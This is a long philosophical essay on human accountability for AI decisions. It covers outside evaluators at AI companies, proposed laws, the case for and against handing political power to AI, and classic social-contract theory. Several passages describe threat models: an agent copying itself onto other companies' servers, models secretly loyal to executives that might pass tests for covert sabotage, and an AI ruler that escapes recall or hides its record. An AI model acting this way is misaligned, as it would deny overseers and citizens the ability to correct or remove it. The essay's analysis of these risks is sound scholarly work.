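The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks something is still wrong in her country. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody dominates them, and that one person dominates another if she can interfere in the other's choices whenever she likes, unchecked. His central example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can do as he pleases only because the master happens to allow it.

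Pettit later supported this view with an argument about flattery. If freedom meant only that nobody interfered with you, the people of the mountain town could make themselves freer by sending the prime minister gifts and praising her speeches until she left them alone. This might well work, but needing to flatter her seems to be a sign that they aren't free.

Interference can also occur without domination. A government taxes people whether they like it or not, but on Pettit's view it doesn't dominate them if they have an equal share of control over it. He thinks equal control requires more than elections, because a majority can also dominate. People need ways to contest particular decisions, for example in court or before an ombudsman. The referendum that closed the small wards would therefore trouble him unless the woman could challenge the result.

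Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that how free people are depends on how likely interference is. If the prime minister will certainly never interfere, people lose very little by living under her. In practice nobody can be certain, since she may fall ill or hand the office to her brother. But Pettit thinks the kind master's slave would be unfree even if the kindness were certain to last, and those who don't share that judgment won't accept his conclusion.

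Niko Kolodny raises a different problem. If your neighbours all joined together, they could do whatever they liked to you, and no constitution could change that. So everyone seems to be always dominated. Pettit can answer that a crowd that would first have to organise itself doesn't yet have that power. This answer helps explain what is special about the obedient AI systems. A tyrant with human followers has to organise them and keep them loyal, and they can put conditions on their help, but the prime minister only has to give the AI systems an order.

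### When accountability weakens control

Accountability need not make AI systems harder to control, because it requires only that people explain their actions afterwards. An engineer who sees at three in the morning that an agent is copying itself onto other companies' servers should be able to shut it down immediately and explain her decision later. If she needs a committee's permission first, the agent may have several more hours to copy itself.

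Leaks are a harder problem. Each person who can inspect an AI company's systems is another person a spy could steal its secrets from. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But a reviewer may need to know those secrets to judge whether a model is dangerous. A company can let a few people inspect its systems in a secure room, but then everyone else has to trust them.

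People who expect blame may also protect themselves in ways that make a system less safe. A manager might skip a test because she would have to report a bad result. Companies can also learn to satisfy the forum instead of dealing with the danger. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with Californian law while keeping another as its real policy. He worries that companies could game any risk report the law required. A forum that can run its own tests is harder to fool than one that only reads reports.

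### Who can question the AI companies?

In the autumn of 2026 the leading American AI companies accepted or proposed several kinds of outside scrutiny. They differ in who asks the questions, what that person or body can see, and what happens if the answers are bad:

| Arrangement | Forum | What it can see | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A committee of the company's own board | Reports from internal teams and an outside auditor | Repairs, but the accord sets no penalties |
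| Evaluators at Anthropic | METR | Most of what the company's own risk assessors see | Bad publicity |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Four outside organisations | What the company agrees each one needs | Bad publicity, within agreed terms |
| Amodei's proposed law | A public agency, with licensed auditors | Risk assessments, tests and evaluators' findings | A ban on training, using or releasing a model |

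### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised four layers of checks. They would monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outsider assess it, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

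Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

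A board committee is still a real forum for holding managers to account, since boards can dismiss chief executives, but it is a poor one for anyone outside the company. If a board approves something that harms the public, the accord gives the public no one else to turn to.

The accord also does not address the danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. The companies promise controls to "ensure that their technology behaves as intended", but the prime minister's drones behave exactly as she intends, so an auditor applying that standard would find nothing to report.

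### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger arrangement earlier that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon pledged the same.

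By 15 October, six people from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, had Anthropic computers, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it has defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR team much as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

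Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval before publishing.

Amodei and Anthropic compare the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but much weaker powers. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its managers, and the bank can't choose a different examiner. Anthropic chose METR, which can only tell other people what it has seen. That may matter a lot if a legislator, a judge or a large customer acts on the information.

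OpenAI announced its own version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on what each assessment needs, they may receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, and may hold discussions with staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce's pilot, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

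Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the assessments, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily, but agrees that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

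The rule about unapproved employees could matter a great deal if a model had a hidden loyalty. The person most likely to know that an executive had tampered with a model is a colleague who saw it happen, and she would have strong reason not to want the company on the call. Apollo is also studying whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model secretly loyal to a junior engineer would fail that test, but one that the company's leaders had deliberately made loyal to themselves might pass.

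The same week, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face intrusion as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has ruled on these allegations, but a court can order a company to produce documents and make its executives testify under oath, and OpenAI had no say in who sued it. A lawsuit is slow and deals mostly with past events, so it can't replace an evaluator who watches a training run as it happens, though the evaluator's records could be useful in the lawsuit.

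### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei accepted in his second essay that voluntary measures aren't enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which he published on 30 November, outlines five principles for American legislation:

- Companies would have to assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
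- A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies.
- Independent evaluators would have employee-like access.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor.
- Models would have to meet stricter safety standards as they became more capable.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that under Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal, authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed unacceptable risks, and could extend the waiting period. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to be shielded from lawsuits because they complied with the rules. An injured person could then sue even if the federal agency had been too friendly with the company.

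Of the four arrangements, only this one would let the forum stop a company against its will. The rules on internal use are especially important for preventing a coup, because a company that wanted exclusive access to a dangerous system would not release it. The waiting period can also protect control by giving people time to study a model before it helps to build the next one.

Nobody has enacted any of it. Mowshowitz supports the principles but asks who would audit the risk reports, who would decide whether they were good enough, and how the tests would be enforced. Representative Greg Casar wants to go further and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That wording appears not to cover the prime minister's systems, because she can control them.

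Anthropic has taken some voluntary steps. It has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when the model is safe enough to train. METR's staff could presumably check some of this from inside the company. The post also mentions that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in October, in a document it filed before selling shares to the public. A false statement in that document could have legal consequences, so for the moment Anthropic's shareholders may have a better claim to a true account of the delay than the people the model might harm.

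All five of Amodei's principles apply to companies. An agency with the power to block a model could stop a chief executive who was building systems loyal to himself. It would have more trouble stopping a president who ordered such systems for the army, because the president would probably have appointed the agency's head and be able to dismiss them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says the proposed tests would mainly cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. A president might cite national security as his reason for wanting the systems. Forethought's suggestion of oversight by several branches of government fits this case better. A legislature or a court could ask the president whom the army's AI systems obey, provided that the systems did not block its messages.

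## Handing over control for good

Suppose that no prime minister seizes power in the country with the closed ward. In 2070, after two years of public debate, 64% of voters choose to have AI systems run the army, the courts and the budget as well as the hospitals. The new law requires engineers to destroy the off-switch, which nobody will be able to rebuild, so that no future prime minister can use it to make the systems obey her alone.

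This is a handover. Unlike people who drift into gradual disempowerment, the citizens know what they are doing.

In 1661, representatives of Denmark's nobles, clergy and townspeople signed documents that gave King Frederick III and his heirs absolute power, and a law of 1665 made the king answerable to God alone. The arrangement was supposed to be permanent, but it lasted only until 1848, when revolutions were spreading across Europe and a crowd marched on the palace in Copenhagen. Danish kings had always needed Danes to collect their taxes and guard their palaces, so their subjects never entirely lost the means to take power back. People ruled by an AI might lose those means entirely if the AI didn't need them for such work.

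### Who wants a handover?

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* makes the fullest recent case for a permanent handover. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought and published it on 24 June 2026. Bentham's Bulldog claims that "the best future for humanity involves us being disempowered in some sense", because AI systems could be kinder than people and could make harder decisions much faster, such as how to divide up the resources of space. They could be kinder because companies can build them with moral aims, whereas evolution had no such aims in shaping people. Bentham's Bulldog adds that these systems should keep thinking about ethics and change their minds for good reasons, since rulers that preserved this century's moral beliefs would also preserve its mistakes.

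Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that AI systems aren't scheming before people hand most decisions over to them. The systems should also be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want, and intelligent enough to make those decisions. They should first have done well at something smaller, such as running a company. The list doesn't require that people be able to take power back.

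Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to representative democracy, in which voters give power to politicians. But voters can dismiss politicians, so they are only delegating power. The post also makes a better comparison, to the way every generation permanently loses power to the next. But people born after a handover, unlike young people who take over from their elders, would live under somebody else's decisions.

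The blogger replies that AI systems may themselves be conscious beings with a claim to political rights, and that excluding them might disenfranchise far more minds than a handover would. If so, perhaps they should have some votes. But software can be copied, and a company that could create a million voters overnight would have a strong incentive to do it.

Much of the argument depends on how much better AI rule would be than human control. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than a tenth of the value of an ideal world, and that human control would probably achieve less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of what was possible. If a failed handover were worth nothing, these guesses would favour a handover with only a 2% chance of producing the ideal world. If another ten years of tests could raise that chance to 50%, they would favour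 waiting even more strongly. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that rushing to superintelligence could be fatal, and that almost everyone could still enjoy its benefits if humanity waited until it was safe. Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a handover now will make one less likely ever to happen.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, saw this differently that June, when he announced that he was joining OpenAI. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described society as an "information processing system" in which everybody works in parallel on how to adapt to AI. He therefore opposed leaving the decisions to a small circle of officials. His argument was about governments, but it also counts against a single AI ruler, unless the AI's copies could gather what millions of people know. The host,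 Nathan Labenz, thought that he and Ball both sensed that individuals now have unusual influence, "before, perhaps, the machines ultimately surpass us".

By October Ball was directly attacking the idea of a handover. In a lecture at Harvard, he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will end up running companies and governments. He said people accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy," he told the audience (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He admitted that he could be wrong. If companies run by AI began to beat human competitors, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as his personal view, explains why AI-run companies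 might win. If human managers only slow a business down, its owners have a strong incentive to let AI run it without them.

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with Ball that humans should stay in charge but finds his defence weak. Ball argued that humanity's history of building civilisation justifies its continued control. That history isn't enough by itself, since the grandchildren of a company's founder may have no right to run the company. A better reason would be that people have a claim to govern their own lives, whoever built the institutions they live under.

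In November Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied on X that it was absurd to attribute such a view to him. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He is more open to letting AI systems do whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. Business Today reported that Altman and Brockman also strongly oppose a gradual handover.

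Critics doubt that this settles much. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for such a technology, and that a legitimate democratic process would start by deciding whether to build it. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's public statements consistent but thinks the only workable way for the AI companies to avoid a handover is not to build superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle" but that organisations that gave more of themselves to AI have kept succeeding.

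### Hobbes and the author of the closed ward

Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about who is responsible after a people gives up its power. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people can escape a war of all against all only by agreeing with one another to obey a sovereign. The sovereign makes no promise to them, so it can't break one. Each subject is the "author" of everything the sovereign does, and therefore can't accuse it of injustice. Hobbes thought sovereigns had a duty to keep their people safe, but answered for it only to God.

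If the AI systems closed another ward in 2071, Hobbes would tell a woman who lost her child that she had closed it herself, because subjects authorize everything their ruler does. His theory leaves no responsibility gap, because humans are responsible for everything, but it also removes accountability, since they have nobody to question and the ruler doesn't have to reply.

Hobbes thought this bargain was tolerable partly because no king could be rich or secure if his subjects were poor and weak. An AI ruler with robots for workers and soldiers could be rich and secure even if its subjects were poor and weak. Hobbes also thought that subjects owed obedience only while the sovereign could protect them, so even under his handover they could stop obeying a king who had lost a war. That right would help them much less against an AI ruler that had stopped protecting them but still controlled every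 weapon.

### Locke's trust

John Locke, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that rulers have power only on trust. The people may remove rulers who betray that trust, and the people judge whether they have. He also argued that a legislature can't transfer its power to make laws, because it holds that power only by delegation. On his view, Parliament couldn't have handed the country over on its own.

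Locke would find a referendum harder to rule out, but he thought nobody could agree to be under another's absolute power. He argued that people don't have absolute power over their own lives, so they can't give it away. On his view, the AI systems would be trustees, and the clause about the off-switch would have no authority. His argument rests on the belief that people belong to God, so readers who don't share it will need another reason to reject the clause.

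Locke's remedy is also in doubt. He expected people with no earthly judge to "appeal to heaven", which meant taking up arms. The risk of losing gave a king some reason to behave. But the citizens of 2071 could have no chance of winning, even if they had every right to rebel.

### Rousseau's lawgiver

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a people can transmit its power but not its will. It can want what its ruler wants today, but it can't promise to want whatever he wants tomorrow. In his view, a people that simply promises to obey stops being one, so the referendum of 2070 would have been the country's last act as a people.

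People who would agree to something if asked haven't yet agreed to it, just as a woman who would certainly accept a marriage proposal isn't married until someone asks her and she says yes. A defender of AI rule could reply that a superintelligent system might predict what the citizens would want tomorrow and do exactly that, but the citizens still wouldn't have agreed to it.

Rousseau thought that finding the best laws would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions without feeling any of them. This "lawgiver" would draft the laws but have no right to enact them, so the people would still have to vote. An AI system might suit that role well. But a lawgiver much cleverer than the voters might persuade them to pass anything, and their votes would then be poor evidence of what they wanted.

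### Mill on selling yourself

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should let people make their own choices, even foolish ones. He made an exception for someone who sells himself into slavery, writing that "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." Mill's reason for respecting a person's choices was that person's freedom, which this choice would end.

Citizens under AI rule might still choose their jobs, friends and religion, so they would lose much less than a slave does. But Mill's slave sells only his own freedom, while the majority in the referendum gave away its own political freedom and that of the 36% who voted no.

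Mill made another exception that defenders of a handover could cite. He worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, and he thought despotism over peoples he called barbarians was legitimate if it improved them. Defenders might argue that humans will be as backward compared with superintelligence as Mill thought colonised peoples were compared with the British. But few readers now accept what he wrote about India, where the rulers judged for themselves that their subjects couldn't govern. An AI ruler would also be judging for itself whether its subjects could govern. Mill's exception was also temporary, ending once people could improve through free discussion, so it wouldn't justify destroying the switch.

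Locke, Rousseau and Mill would all deny that the vote could bind the citizens for ever, but they were writing about rights. If a judge declares a slave contract void and officials enforce the ruling, the slave can walk away. But the citizens would still have no off-switch if a judge declared the referendum void in 2071.

### The first year, the fiftieth and the two-hundredth

A defender of the fourth condition might say that humans would remain accountable anyway, because the handover was a human decision. For results they could foresee, the ministers who proposed the law and the citizens who voted for it can meet the tracing condition, because they understood their own part. How far this goes depends on when somebody asks:

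| | 2071 (year 1) | 2120 (year 50) | 2270 (year 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the systems do | Close another small ward | Stop training human doctors | Halve the number of children people may have |
| Could the voters foresee it? | Yes, tests had predicted it | Perhaps; a few critics warned of it | No |
| Who from 2070 can answer? | The ministers and most voters | A few voters, all at least 68 | Nobody |
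| What consequences can people impose? | Disgrace, and penalties if the systems enforce them | Disgrace | None |

In 2071 the reply works fairly well. An inquiry can ask the ministers why they went ahead after seeing the tests, and they can give their reasons. This meets the system claim but not the decision claim.

In 2120, a young man who had hoped to become a doctor could ask his grandmother why she voted yes. She might say that her own mother had died waiting for an operation, and that everyone had promised that people could still study medicine. Her answer may be honest and moving, but she can't fix his problem, and he has little way to hold her accountable.

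The voters could not have foreseen the result in 2270, though they could have foreseen that some results would be unpredictable. If they took an unreasonable gamble, they are to blame for it. But they would be to blame for the same gamble whether the systems limited births or moved every town inland, so blaming them does not give the parents of 2270 a reason why they may have only one child.

The voters are also dead by then, so nobody can question or punish them, though historians can still blame them. The systems might explain the rule to every parent more clearly than any minister could, but nobody could penalize the systems if they explained it poorly.

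Institutions can sometimes answer for decisions that their present members didn't make. In 2010 Germany made its final payment on debts from its First World War reparations. In 2008 Kevin Rudd, Australia's prime minister, apologised in parliament for earlier governments that had taken Aboriginal children from their families. Rudd could speak for those governments because he led the same state and could change its policies. After the handover, the AI ruler is the institution that continues, so no human holds the office that would have to answer for the handover.

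The people of 2270 never agreed to the handover. Locke and Rousseau both denied that parents could give away their children's freedom. Nobody consents to the constitution they are born under, but most constitutions can be amended, and the living share responsibility for a rule they could change and don't. The descendants of the voters of 2070 can't reverse the handover, so they aren't responsible for it.

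### Delegation with a way back

The country could have given the AI systems just as much work without making the arrangement permanent. The simplest safeguard is an expiry date, which Thomas Jefferson proposed for every constitution and law in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He chose nineteen years because he had calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about that long. Madison replied that regular expiry would cause upheaval, and that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones set up.

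An expiry date does not limit a ruler who controls the renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's government make laws without parliament for four years. When the act was due to expire in 1937, his party controlled parliament, which renewed it.

Rousseau wanted regular assemblies to vote on whether to keep the present form of government and on whether to leave it in the hands of those now in charge. Authority delegated to AI systems should end unless people vote to renew it, so that the systems gain nothing by delaying the vote. People would also need to count the votes themselves, keep command of enough of the army to enforce the result, and remain able to run the water supply without the systems.

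Keep The Future Human goes further and argues that people should make all the key decisions. When a system acts by itself, its makers should state the probability that it will exceed its limits and justify that estimate. They might one day prove mathematically that a person can shut the system down. Such a proof would be valuable, but voters would still have to decide when to shut it down.

Suppose the citizens vote every ten years, and each time there is a 2% chance that the systems have begun to rule badly. The citizens judge good and bad rulers equally accurately:

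| How often the citizens judge correctly | Chance that a recalled ruler was bad | How much worse keeping a bad ruler must be than losing a good one for a recall to be worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 8% | 12 times |
| 60% | 3% | 33 times |
| 50% | 2% | 49 times |

For example, voters with 95% accuracy correctly recall a bad ruler in 1.9% of cases and mistakenly recall a good one in 4.9%, so about 28% of recalled rulers are bad (1.9 ÷ 6.8). At 50% accuracy, their votes are no better than a coin toss. If the systems also write the news, accuracy could fall below 50%, because a bad ruler would have more reason than a good one to hide its record.

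Even citizens who judge poorly can make good use of recall if it is easy and reversible. People dismiss lawyers without knowing much law, and they can rehire a lawyer they were wrong to dismiss. The country could run one region without the systems for five years and compare the results, which would also keep some people in practice at governing. It could consult AI advisers from several rival companies, although advisers trained on the same data might make the same mistakes.

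Citizens may also recall a ruler that has done nothing wrong, because they would rather decide for themselves. They don't need to understand the ruler's reasoning to know they would prefer this. If people died during the changeover, somebody could ask those who campaigned for the recall whether it was worth it.

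## Whether a good future needs accountable humans

Voters who recall an AI ruler because they would rather decide for themselves want control. The woman from the mountain town wanted an answer, and the argument that a human must give her one has four steps:

1. People have a claim to a justification for decisions that shape their lives.
2. The justification must come from someone they can question and hold to it.
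3. An AI system cannot be that someone.
4. So a human must be.

This argument doesn't quite establish the fourth condition. It concerns what people have a claim to, and a future in which some claims go unmet might still be good, just as a marriage can still be good after a broken promise. Anyone who thinks that a future without accountable humans isn't good has to add that leaving this particular claim unmet is enough to keep a future from being good, whatever else it contains.

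### Why the woman might have a claim

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues, roughly, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any one person would have against it with the strongest complaint any one person would have against the alternatives. We don't add up different people's complaints, so many small ones can't outweigh one large one.

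On this view, a decision should be justifiable to everyone it affects, but it can be justifiable even if nobody ever justifies it. The hospital planner may have had excellent reasons, which no human has discovered, for closing the ward. To derive a duty to explain decisions, we have to test a principle about explaining, such as "people with power over others never need to explain how they use it". Those under that power could reasonably reject this principle, because without an explanation they couldn't tell whether the powerful had treated them fairly, and explaining is usually a very small burden.

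Requiring an AI's decisions to be explainable can do serious harm. Suppose engineers could build a planner whose reasons anyone could follow, but forty more mothers would die each year under it than under an opaque one. Each of those forty would have a stronger complaint than a woman who gets no explanation of the opaque planner's decision. Under Scanlon's test, the opaque planner would probably be permissible, though a minister might still have to explain why she chose it.

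Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) further supports the idea that the justification must come from someone. If a man is standing on your foot, you or any bystander could tell him that pain is bad and that he can reduce it by moving. You could also demand that he move because he has no right to stand there, and then he has to answer to you if he stays. Darwall thinks moral obligation always involves this kind of authority to make demands and to blame people who ignore them. A leaflet about ward closures might give the woman every relevant fact without acknowledging that she was entitled to ask.

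Darwall's account depends heavily on resentment, blame and similar responses, which philosophers call reactive attitudes. *Responsibility gaps and technology* lists their significance among the main questions still in dispute. Someone who thinks we would be better off without blame will find Darwall less convincing. People can also have the authority he describes without having power. A slave is entitled to demand his freedom from a master who laughs at him, so people could keep their claim to an answer in a world where they had no hope of getting one.

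### A ruler that explains everything

Suppose that after the handover of 2070, the AI ruler governs better than any human government ever has. It has never lied to anyone, and nobody can remove it. It has closed another maternity ward, and a woman who lost her child asks why. The AI replies at once that the ward had only two midwives, and that it expected moving them to the valley hospital to save about three babies a year. It says it knew that a death like her child's was possible, but its snow forecast was too optimistic. It apologises, but when she asks whether it would make the same decision again, it says yes.

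No minister has ever given a better explanation. If she finds a mistake in the ruler's reasoning, it thanks her and changes the decision. But if it still disagrees with her at the end of the conversation, neither she nor anyone else can do anything more.

A welfarist judges a society by how well its people fare, and would probably think she lacks nothing except her child, whom no government could have been certain to save. If living under a ruler she can't remove makes her miserable, that counts against the society, but saving three babies a year would easily outweigh it.

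A democrat would say that the citizens lack an equal say in how their country is run, just as the subjects of an excellent king do. Appointing a human to defend the ruler's decisions in court wouldn't fix this, because that person could answer every question without giving anyone a vote.

Pettit, who thinks people are unfree if anyone has unchecked power over them, would say that the ruler's subjects have no way to contest decisions and win. Aguirre (2025) raises a related worry in *Keep the Future Human*, that even if a superintelligence treated people well, "the future would belong to it, not us".

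The democrat and Pettit both object mainly to the loss of collective control, so this ruler is a poor test of the fourth condition. The country with the closed ward is a better one, because its parliament can still switch the planner off:

| View | What the woman lacks under the AI ruler | What she lacks in the country with the closed ward |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarist | Nothing, if people fare well | Nothing, if people fare well |
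| Democrat | An equal say | Information that would help her and others vote well |
| Defender of non-domination | Any check on the ruler | A way to contest the decision that harmed her |

In the second country, the democrat wants the ministry to explain itself so that citizens can vote sensibly. Pettit would also want the woman to be able to challenge the closure herself, and he would want the same if a referendum had closed the ward.

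### Choices nobody should have to answer for

Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He focuses on tragic choices, in which obligations or values conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor with time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, faces such a choice.

Some philosophers deny that the conflict is real, arguing that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor has no duty to save both patients. Others think that a calculation, perhaps of the years of healthy life each patient would gain, settles what she should do. Danaher borrows a reply from Bernard Williams, who thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. A woman who thought it was Friday stops believing it when she looks at a calendar, but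 a woman who turns down a job in Lisbon for one in Oslo may still want to live in Lisbon. Similarly, a doctor who chose correctly may still feel that she failed the patient who died.

Danaher describes three ways of coping:

| Strategy | What people do | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Persuade themselves there was no conflict | Less distress, and they can get on with their work | They ignore the truth, and the illusion may collapse |
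| Delegation | Let someone or something else choose | The burden moves to whoever can bear it better | It may crush the person who takes it on, and the others may lose their moral judgment |
| Responsibilisation | Choose, and accept responsibility | They develop as moral agents | Others may blame them harshly and unfairly |

Danaher gives Facebook's content moderators as one example of people who suffer from delegation, because they look at traumatising material so that others don't have to. If machines can't suffer, a machine could take over a tragic choice without distress. But people get the full benefit only if they don't look for a human to blame. Danaher would delegate only tragic choices to machines, and only to reliable ones, and he wants people to keep making enough difficult decisions to stay good at them.

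An obvious alternative is to toss a coin. Danaher doesn't object to this when two patients have equal claims, but a hospital dividing its budget among fifty treatments needs something that can weigh them against each other.

Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget are just as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing a good decision-maker can be blameless even if the decision turns out to be terrible. For example, two farmers who quarrel over a field may be wise to let an arbitrator divide it, and they aren't to blame for where he puts the fence. Danaher adds that people often shouldn't be blamed for tragic choices, so the managers may not be to blame even if they divide the budget themselves.

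This reply leaves out that someone else can question the farmers' arbitrator, and a farmer may trust him only for that reason. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that people accept judges partly because they can appeal and because judges can get into trouble for misconduct.

Danaher also considers "agency laundering", in which people hide their part in a decision behind a machine. When journalists found that Facebook's software had offered advertisers antisemitic categories of users, the company promised to change but cited the software's complexity to deny responsibility. Danaher proposes asking openly, before anyone delegates a choice, whether it really is tragic. He would also use a social insurance fund to compensate victims of unexpected harm. These are good ideas, but somebody also has to check afterwards, because a ministry could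 describe a closure as a tragic choice when it had forgotten that the road floods in March.

His last objection is that using a machine can make a tragic choice harder to ignore, because programmers have to specify exactly what it should give up. Some US courts use software called COMPAS to predict which defendants will reoffend, and in 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it raised more false alarms about black defendants than white ones. Suppose that half of the defendants in one group will reoffend and a fifth of those in another. In both groups, the software catches 80% of future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend:

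| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of harmless defendants wrongly flagged | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

The software is equally accurate for both groups by two measures, but it is four times as likely to flag a harmless person in group A as one in the other group. Unless its predictions become perfect, its designers can fix this only by making it less equal in some other way.

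Some people see an advantage in software bringing such conflicts into the open. Danaher replies that engineers could sometimes deliberately build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing values. This is the least attractive part of his argument, because such a system can hide carelessness as easily as it hides a tragic conflict between values.

Danaher gives good reasons to blame people less. But a health minister, like the director of the automatic ferry, can answer for what happened without being to blame for it. She might tell the woman that there weren't enough midwives for both towns and that any choice would have put somebody at risk.

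### Could an AI system answer?

In 2025 Albania's government said it had appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement. Leibo and colleagues cite this as an example of the belief that machines are free of the interests that corrupt officials. If Albania's parliament wanted to question the agent about a contract, the agent could presumably reply fluently, members could criticise its reasons, and the government could replace it. That covers much of Bovens's definition of accountability. It is less clear whether the agent's stated reasons would be the ones that led to its decision, and whether anything could count as a consequence for it.

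*No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work in AI, argues that accountability is incomplete when it is directed at an agent that can't understand, experience or internalise a penalty. It calls this problem "sanction incapacity". One interviewee, an AI strategy adviser, said there was probably little point in punishing a machine that you couldn't rehabilitate.

But engineers can retrain an AI system, and this may change its behaviour more reliably than prison changes a burglar's. Leibo and colleagues list four purposes of sanctions: deterring others, satisfying people's need for justice, taking a faulty system out of use, and correcting it. Only the second might require the system to suffer. Sparrow thought that punishment had to make its target suffer, so he would call the last two purposes repair rather than punishment.

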